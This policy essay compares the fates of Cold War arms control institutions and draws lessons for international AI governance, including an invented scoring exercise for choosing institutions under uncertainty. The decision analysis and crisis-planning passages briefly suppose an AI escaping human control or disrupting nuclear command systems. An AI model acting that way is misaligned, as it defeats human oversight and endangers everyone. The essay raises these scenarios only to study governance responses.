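### How the arms control treaties ended

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, with inspectors watching. From 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so inspectors couldn't settle the dispute. The United States also objected that China, which wasn't a party, was free to build such missiles, and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

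The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft with approved cameras over each other's territory. The United States left in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights, and Russia followed a year later. Most of the other members stayed, but the United States and Russia could no longer use the treaty to observe each other's territory. The United States lost little by leaving because it had excellent satellites and needed the flights less than its allies did.

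New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation over Western support for Ukraine but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to them informally for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*).

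Hostility was only part of the reason. Trump wanted a better treaty, and American officials wanted one that covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to negotiate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the former Pentagon official Austin Long says New START's limits suited an earlier time. A treaty between two powers became less useful once there was a third power to worry about, and the same could happen to a US-China agreement on AI.

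Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said that Moscow would continue to observe the limits as long as the United States did. Talks on a replacement have made no progress. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue, and in late September the Kremlin said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but this agreement sets no numerical limits.

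On the day New START's limits expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military talks, which Washington had halted before the invasion of Ukraine (Reuters' *US, Russia to reestablish military-to-military talks* (2026)).

### What did the survivors have in common?

Five features plausibly help an institution survive changes in rivalry: a narrow task, a gain for both sides at each step, little exposure of secrets, permanent staff, and usefulness to both sides in a crisis. The hotline had all five, but the naval agreement has no permanent staff of its own, the IAEA's task is broad, and the smallpox campaign was not useful in a crisis.

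The remaining possible explanations are mutual gain and low exposure of secrets. Mutual gain separates the survivors from the Baruch Plan, whose opening step helped only one side, but not from the three treaties, which also served both sides when they began. Low exposure fits the cases better, because the survivors revealed little about either superpower's forces, whereas all three treaties opened those forces to foreign inspectors or cameras. This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's argument that states resist monitoring that exposes their weaknesses. But the survivors may instead have lasted because none of them limited the superpowers' own main weapons, while two of the three treaties did.

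RAND researchers who looked at current interests instead of history expected a similar pattern, with great-power cooperation being rare, narrow and often limited to making competition safer. RAND's *Little in Common*, which predates Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, rated the prospects for US cooperation with China and Russia on 22 security issues. The only "high" rating was for cooperation with China on promoting global stability.

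The hotline between North and South Korea does not fit this pattern well. It has a narrow purpose, exposes almost nothing and would be useful to both sides in a crisis, yet North Korea has repeatedly stopped answering when tensions rose. In February 2016, after South Korea closed a jointly run factory park in response to missile tests, the line went silent for almost two years (Arms Control Association). Refusing to answer is an easy way to protest, so a channel lasts only if both sides value it more than the chance to protest by cutting it off. Washington and Moscow had unusually good reason to value theirs that much, because each could destroy the other. The INF Treaty departs from the pattern in the opposite way. It exposed a great deal and banned weapons that both sides had deployed, but it lasted 32 years and outlived the Soviet Union.

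Eight cases are weak evidence, especially when people look for a pattern after they know which institutions survived. Suppose each of the four features other than mutual gain appears by chance in half of all institutions. The probability that at least one of them appears in all four survivors is then about 23 per cent, even if none of them affects survival. The cases aren't independent either. All of them involve the same two governments, which both had nuclear weapons for most of the period and wanted to keep other countries from getting them. Friendlier relations can also weaken an institution, as they did at Intelsat.

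An institution can also do more good than one that outlasts it. The INF Treaty removed thousands of missiles before it ended. The Moscow–Washington hotline has existed for more than sixty years, but nobody knows whether it has prevented a war, so the treaty may well have been worth more.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Private companies develop frontier AI, whereas governments owned the bombs, the warships and most of the early nuclear laboratories. A Soviet admiral could order his captains to stop harassing American ships, but an official in Washington may have to learn from a company that something has gone wrong before acting.

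AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons. Warheads and submarines stay in service for decades, so a limit of 1,550 warheads meant roughly the same thing in 2026 as in 2011. A limit on training compute can become outdated within a year or two. Because software is easy to copy, inspectors can't be confident that a model's weights are gone, as they could after watching a crew cut up a missile.

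The hardest difference to get around is that AI's civilian value is enormous and inseparable from its military value. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because inspectors could hardly check its military uses without also seeing economic secrets.

These differences matter least for communication and rules about behaviour. A hotline works the same way whatever the emergency, and rules like those in the naval agreement don't require anyone to count or destroy anything. The differences matter most for treaties like New START, which depend on objects staying the same long enough for inspectors to count them.

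Zaidi and Dafoe note that today's great powers know more about each other than the Americans and Soviets did in 1946, which may make AI easier to govern than nuclear weapons were. But by 1946 everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while the worst dangers of AI are still predictions.

### What writers on AI take from these cases

Some writers think the Baruch Plan shows that ambition is a mistake. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the blogger Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that designers should make it politically easier for states to give up authority. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that influential people in a country with a monopoly on the bomb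 seriously considered giving it up, so radical plans can win official backing for a while. But the backing was often shallow. Baruch and his team wanted only a deal that required little of the United States, and dropped the idea when they couldn't get one.

The more cautious lesson looks better supported, since states created the weaker IAEA but never adopted the Baruch Plan. But the IAEA left the superpowers free to build tens of thousands of warheads. Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone can fairly reply that a feasible agency like the IAEA wouldn't be enough.

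In a study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that AI plans which freeze one country's lead will look equally unfair. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. If they are right, it would be a mistake for the United States to try to win first and negotiate afterwards, at least for any agreement that China has to join willingly.

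Writers also disagree about inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares nuclear, chemical and biological agreements, concludes that verification is essential and that AI agreements may need access to code and data centres. But as the end of New START shows, good inspections can confirm that both sides are complying without making either side want to continue. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds other writers divided over whether AI verification could ever match nuclear verification. The more hopeful, such as Baker in a 2023 study, rely on checks on chips.

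Another approach is to make forbidden systems easier to recognise. Hickey, also in that review, takes this lesson from the INF Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry verifiable marks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from large markets (Kreps and colleagues). This approach is weaker for AI than for missiles because an army can run an ordinary commercial model on ordinary chips without the required marks, while a missile can't pass for a civilian machine.

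## How can institutions be chosen before the future is known?

Governments have to start building institutions before they know which future is coming, because inspectors, tests and agreed procedures take years to prepare. A common way to choose is to give each future a probability and pick the option with the best average result. This is hard for AI, since forecasters with the same data disagree widely and most teams that write scenarios don't assign them probabilities. Planners can also use methods that depend less on forecasts.

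### Choosing without agreed odds

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts don't know, or the people deciding can't agree on, how the main forces interact, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. AI policy has all three problems. People disagree about whether racing is advantageous, when AGI might arrive, and whether domination by a rival would be worse than a risk of extinction.

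Their method, developed at RAND, starts with four lists: the available actions, the uncertain factors planners can't control, the standards by which different people would judge the results, and the possible relationships between these. A computer combines them into hundreds or even millions of scenarios. People then suggest a strategy, the computer searches for futures in which the strategy fails, and people revise it. The aim is to find a strategy that is robust across many futures and by the values of different parties.

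Lempert and his co-authors looked for a robust strategy for global sustainable development in the twenty-first century. No fixed strategy was robust, so they turned to strategies that change as events unfold. They also searched for the futures in which their preferred strategy performed worst.

The full method would be hard to apply to AI institutions because nobody has a tested model of how an inspectorate would change an AI race, whereas economic growth and population have long statistical records. A million scenarios built on guesses would look much more precise than they were. But planners can use the same reasoning with a few scenarios and rough scores.

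### An example with three futures

Suppose planners are choosing among an incident channel, an inspection agency and a joint project to develop frontier AI. The scores below are invented. They represent each institution's expected added value, so they already account for the chance that states never create the institution or that it fails.

| | Hostile race | Managed rivalry | Broad cooperation | Lowest score | Average at equal odds | Largest regret |
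|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 8 |
| Inspection agency | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 4.7 | 4 |
| Joint project | −4 | 2 | 10 | −4 | 2.7 | 7 |

The agency scores 0 in a hostile race because rivals would refuse to admit its inspectors. The joint project scores −4 there because it might spread dangerous methods before collapsing. The channel is least useful in broad cooperation, where governments have many other ways to talk.

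A planner who cares only about the worst case would pick the channel, which adds at least 2 points in every future. This rule is sensible for someone who can't tolerate a loss, but it gives no weight to the much larger gains the agency could bring in two of the three futures.

Regret accounts for those missed gains by measuring the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. In broad cooperation, the joint project yields 10 and the channel yields 2, so the channel's regret is 8. The agency's regret is 3 in a hostile race, 0 in a managed rivalry and 4 in broad cooperation. Its largest regret is therefore 4, compared with 8 for the channel and 7 for the joint project, so a planner who wants to minimize the largest regret would pick the agency.

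The agency also has the best average if the three futures are equally likely. To see how much this depends on the odds, let *h* be the chance of a hostile race and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The channel then averages 3 points whatever *h* is, and the agency averages 7 × (1 − *h*). The channel overtakes the agency when

*h* > 4/7

or about 57 per cent. One planner may think a hostile race is 20 per cent likely and another 50 per cent, but both should choose the agency if they go by the average. They need to settle their disagreement only if their estimates fall on different sides of 57 per cent.

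Planners could also choose a staged design, which starts as an incident channel and adds inspections when relations allow. Suppose it scores 3 in a hostile race, 7 in a managed rivalry and 5 in broad cooperation. It scores slightly lower than the agency in the two friendlier futures because its inspections start later. Its lowest score, 3, and its average, 5, are both higher than those of any other option. If the two friendlier futures are equally likely, its expected score is higher than the agency's whenever the probability of a hostile race is above 25 per cent.

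The staged design's largest regret is higher than the agency's, though, at 5 points compared with 4, because in broad cooperation it yields 5 points less than the joint project. If planners dismissed the joint project as politically impossible, the staged design's largest regret would fall to 1 and the agency's to 3. An option that nobody intends to choose can therefore change which of the others looks best, which is a good reason not to rely on regret alone.

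### Writing change into an agreement

Whether a staged design can adapt depends on what its founding agreement allows. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued that states deliberately design institutions to solve particular problems. They compared institutions by who belongs, which issues they cover, which tasks they centralise, who controls them and how flexible they are.

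International agreements can include two kinds of flexibility. An **escape clause** lets a member respond to an unexpected problem, such as a sudden rise in steel imports, without changing the agreement for everyone else. A **review clause** lets members renegotiate the agreement itself. In the strictest version, called a sunset clause, the agreement ends unless members renew it. Commodity agreements, for example, typically expire after five to seven years.

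AI agreements would need more frequent reviews, at least for technical rules such as limits on training compute. The founding principles could last longer, so that members don't have to renegotiate them each time they adjust a technical limit. Frequent reviews are risky because a dissatisfied member can let the agreement lapse, and New START shows that states may have no replacement ready.

Escape clauses are more dangerous for AI than for trade. A government that raises a steel tariff in an emergency can lower it later, but a state that suspends a training limit for six months keeps the model it trained. An AI agreement could reasonably let members postpone a report or a routine inspection, as long as they told the others why. It shouldn't let them suspend a rule if even a short breach would do permanent harm.

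Koremenos and colleagues think flexibility can help states that are unsure how the world works, but not those unsure whether others are complying. If alignment turned out to be easier than expected, members could use a review clause to relax their limits. They would still need verification to find out whether a rival was secretly training a forbidden model.

If a member asks for looser limits, others may suspect that it just wants to race, even if it has new evidence about safety. Agreed **triggers** can reduce this suspicion by tying changes to events that everyone can observe. Sarma and colleagues say governments should reassess their plans if, for example, AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research. An agreement could require the next stage, such as inspections of large training runs, to start when either event happens.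 But AI companies hold much of the evidence, and Sarma and colleagues expect some to be reluctant to share it. A trigger that depends on one company's figures might go off too late, so it would be safer to use several indicators from different sources.

**Separable functions** let one part of an institution survive the failure of another. Suppose rivals have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on an incident channel and a 20 per cent chance of agreeing on inspections. A single treaty requiring both would have at most a 20 per cent chance, and the rivals may lose the channel because of a dispute over inspections. MacCarthy and Schonander use similar reasoning to propose keeping technical exchanges between the United States and China separate from talks on export controls and regulation. They would postpone red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides had built some trust.

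But linking issues can also help. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, and some of those states might have refused without it. It therefore makes sense to separate the functions that everyone wants, such as warnings, and to link functions when a state needs something in return for accepting a burden. For example, a state might admit inspectors in exchange for access to advanced AI.

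**Open membership** suits some functions better than others. Koremenos and colleagues expect membership to be more restricted when states have more to gain by cheating. One reason is that when members punish violations by suspending cooperation, a single unreliable member can repeatedly interrupt it for everyone. States could therefore open an incident protocol to every country from the start, but begin a limit on training with only the few countries able to break it. Publishing the conditions for joining would show other countries how to qualify, and might make them less likely to undermine the rules from outside.

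Koremenos and colleagues offer what they call conjectures, mainly about why states choose particular designs. A state may choose a flexible agreement because such agreements work well under uncertainty, or because the state wants an easy way out. Thompson's *Rational Design in Motion* examines whether uncertainty explains the flexibility of climate agreements. But even a clear link between uncertainty and flexible rules wouldn't show that those rules reduce emissions, or that similar ones would make AI safer.

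### One central body or several overlapping ones?

Separate functions may not need a common organisation. In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that interest in a single institution had faded within a year. It predicted a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. Climate policy works this way, with separate treaties, a scientific panel and several funds.

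The Carnegie Endowment gives three reasons for governing AI through several bodies. Governments need to make progress on several tasks at once, and each task can go to a body designed for it. Each body can have different members, so a small group can act where a universal one would be too slow. States can also start with voluntary principles instead of waiting for a treaty that may take years to negotiate.

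Overlapping bodies also have serious drawbacks. They may duplicate work, contradict each other or leave some dangers uncovered. States that dislike one body's rules can turn to a more lenient one or set up their own. The Carnegie Endowment cites cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers left the rules there extremely fragmented.

Events since 2024 have largely matched this forecast, with separate arrangements at the UN, among friendly countries and between the United States and China. This shows that states find separate bodies easier to create, but not whether those bodies work. Chatham House concludes that no existing international body has yet made substantial progress on global AI governance.

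The choice should depend on how much harm conflicting rules or gaps in coverage would do. If two bodies set different tests for the same model, its developer has extra work, but if a limit on dangerous training leaves out one country with enough chips to do that training, the limit may fail completely. Overlapping bodies are therefore good enough for research, warnings and many standards, whereas a strict limit on training needs one set of rules and one accepted way to decide who has broken them.

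### Institutions can change the odds

The averages in the example rest on the unrealistic assumption that the choice of institution has no effect on which future arrives. A channel that stopped an accident from looking like an attack might keep a managed rivalry from turning into a hostile race. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that describes eight possible AI worlds, also argues that policymakers' decisions can influence which one emerges, at least on the margins.

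Even a small effect on which future occurs can outweigh the differences between institutions, because the futures differ so much. Suppose that, without any of these institutions, the world would score 20 points in a hostile race and 45 in a managed rivalry. If all the futures are equally likely, the agency averages 1.7 points more than the channel. But if the channel also shifted 7 percentage points of probability from a hostile race to a managed rivalry, it would gain 1.8 points and overtake the agency.

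An institution's added value includes any effect it has in making politics friendlier or more hostile. A joint project limited to American allies, for example, might alarm China and make a hostile race more likely.

Nobody can measure these effects in advance, so an advocate can justify almost any institution by assuming that it will improve relations. A useful check is to work out how large the effect would have to be to change the decision, then ask whether an effect that large is believable. Seven percentage points seems a lot to expect from a new channel with no public record of use. One point is easier to believe but wouldn't change the choice in this example.

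Planners can also start from the future they want and work backwards to steps that might lead there, a method called backcasting. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop in June 2024 with 12 participants, including two former members of Congress. The participants imagined that it was 2045 and AI had helped people flourish, then described what had happened between 2025 and 2030 to make this possible. They also studied earlier technologies to keep their stories realistic. One idea they discussed was international cooperation to prevent fragmented rules and markets.

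Backcasting can reveal steps that planners would miss if they treated the odds of each future as fixed. But because every scenario had to end well, the exercise provides no evidence that the steps would work, or that they would be harmless if the hoped-for future didn't happen.

### When a modest start blocks something better

A staged design depends on governments going on to the later stages. They might stop at the first because a weak institution lets them say they have dealt with the problem. Institutions can also be very hard to change once they exist. Koremenos and colleagues point out that in 2001 Germany and Japan still hadn't managed to reverse the 1944–45 decision to exclude them from permanent membership of the UN Security Council.

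The staged design's scores of 7 and 5 depend on governments adding inspections whenever relations allow. If governments kept only the channel in even one of every six such cases, the design's average would fall to 4.7, the same as the agency's.

The history of trade is more encouraging. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had no clause requiring members to renegotiate it, but their regular rounds of talks led to the stronger World Trade Organization. The countries that produced most patents also took intellectual property to the new organisation, because it could enforce rules better than the existing UN agency. They could do this because the agency had no exclusive right to the subject. The freedom to choose between institutions can therefore help states that want stricter rules, though it is a drawback when states want lenient ones.

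Asia Society warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. Money and staff for the second stage therefore matter as much as a promise to reach it. A founding agreement could also set a date for members to vote on inspections, so that any who opposed them would have to refuse openly. Scher and colleagues would start research on verification long before there was a limit to verify, which would give members one less excuse to stop at the first stage.

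### When the robust choice does too little

A robust institution may do very little in the future with the highest stakes. An incident channel doesn't protect against a superintelligence that its developers can't control. None of the three futures in the example includes that danger.

Suppose planners add a fourth future, in which AI is about to escape human control, and keep the other three equally likely. A verified halt to AI development would add 80 points in the fourth future, where the staged design would add only 3, but it would subtract 3 points in each of the others. The halt then has the better average if the fourth future is more than about 9 per cent likely. Its largest regret is 13, compared with 77 for the staged design. Worst-case reasoning still favours the staged design, but only because it compares the lowest scores, 3 for the staged design and −3 for the halt, ignoring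 how terrible the fourth future would be without a halt.

An option can therefore look robust because planners left out the future in which it fails. But if they include extreme futures, a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any precaution. The 80-point gain is also calculated as if the halt were certain to work. If it had only a one-in-eight chance of working, the expected gain would be 10 points. The fourth future would then have to be more than 53 per cent likely for the halt to have the better average, assuming the halt still lost as many points in the other futures. Someone who wants a halt has to argue both that the danger is likely enough and that governments could make the halt work.

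Planners can reduce this conflict by following a robust plan while preparing for a more drastic one. They could run an incident channel now while developing verification tools, recording where chips are and writing emergency rules. These steps would cost much less than a halt, and would make a halt more likely to work if governments ever wanted one.

### What to prepare before a crisis

Governments may not build strong institutions until something goes badly wrong. Chatham House identifies four structural barriers that make early cooperation unlikely.

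The most obvious obstacle to cooperation is the rivalry between the United States and China. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, and China can't accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training processes. International institutions also have little power to enforce rules and too few technical experts, and the United States has withdrawn from several of them.

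Private companies have far more money and knowledge than the officials who are supposed to oversee them. In 2023, Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. The largest cloud companies will have capital spending of $527 billion in 2026, according to industry estimates. The last barrier is a loss of shared facts and values. States can't enforce an agreement if they disagree about what counts as evidence of a violation.

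The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 and the incident channel announced in September have changed some of this. But neither country has yet accepted an enforceable international limit on frontier AI, so Chatham House's main argument still holds.

Chatham House's view is that durable governance may come only after a crisis. The Moscow–Washington hotline fits this view, since it followed the Cuban missile crisis. But a crisis may do so much damage that cooperation becomes impossible. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Such a crisis could start a war before anyone could negotiate.

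A crisis might persuade two rivals to sign an agreement, but it wouldn't give them trained inspectors or a trusted way to establish the facts. Preparation is therefore most valuable for what a crisis can't supply. The entries in the table are inferences from Chatham House's account, not Chatham House's recommendations.

| Barrier | What a crisis might change | What governments could prepare |
|---|---|---|
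| Rivalry between the leading powers | Doing nothing becomes more costly than agreeing | Draft agreements, with steps that help both sides |
| Weak international institutions | Money and political support, but not experience | Trained staff and tested verification tools |
| Companies' advantage over regulators | Public support for stronger powers | Laws on emergency access to evidence |
| Loss of shared facts and values | Possibly nothing, if each side blames the other | An agreed procedure for investigating incidents |

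RAND researchers have made several proposals for national preparation. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six types of strategy and end with "no-regret" steps that could serve as the foundation of an American one. Very few steps are the best choice in every future, which is what "no-regret" literally means. A more practical standard is that a step should do some good in every future and leave later choices open. The incident channel in the example meets that standard, but the joint project doesn't, because it does harm in a hostile race. Training more government experts to evaluate AI models would probably also meet the standard, since they would be useful whether the United States was negotiating with China or competing with it.

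In May 2026, RAND published contingency plans for working with China, with five potential lines of effort. According to Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), their central premise is that the United States benefits from keeping future engagement possible. Officials can take this approach even if they think cooperation is unlikely, as long as they believe they might one day want it. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly argues that some measures that now seem infeasible or unnecessary will later look urgent.

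A contingency plan has to be detailed enough to use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends plans as specific as the nuclear war plans the United States kept from 1961 to 2003. They would cover threats of war from a nuclear-armed rival, evidence that China was about to reach AGI first, and an attempt by people inside an American project to seize power. If the United States paused its project because of a dangerous capability, it would tell China, ideally give it verifiable evidence of the danger, and begin work towards a non-proliferation treaty.

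The evidence would be the hardest part to prepare because the details that made it credible might also reveal too much, as with an incident warning. The two governments could decide in advance which experts would examine such evidence and what they could report. They could then practise on an older model that was no longer secret.

Rules that governments write during a crisis are also likely to fit that crisis too closely. After an AI-driven cyberattack, they might agree on strict controls for AI agents but neglect biological weapons. They might also create emergency powers that nobody later removes. A draft written in advance could cover several kinds of incident and make emergency measures expire after a year unless members renewed them. Governments may find it easier to agree on fair rules before an accident, when none of them knows whose AI will cause it.
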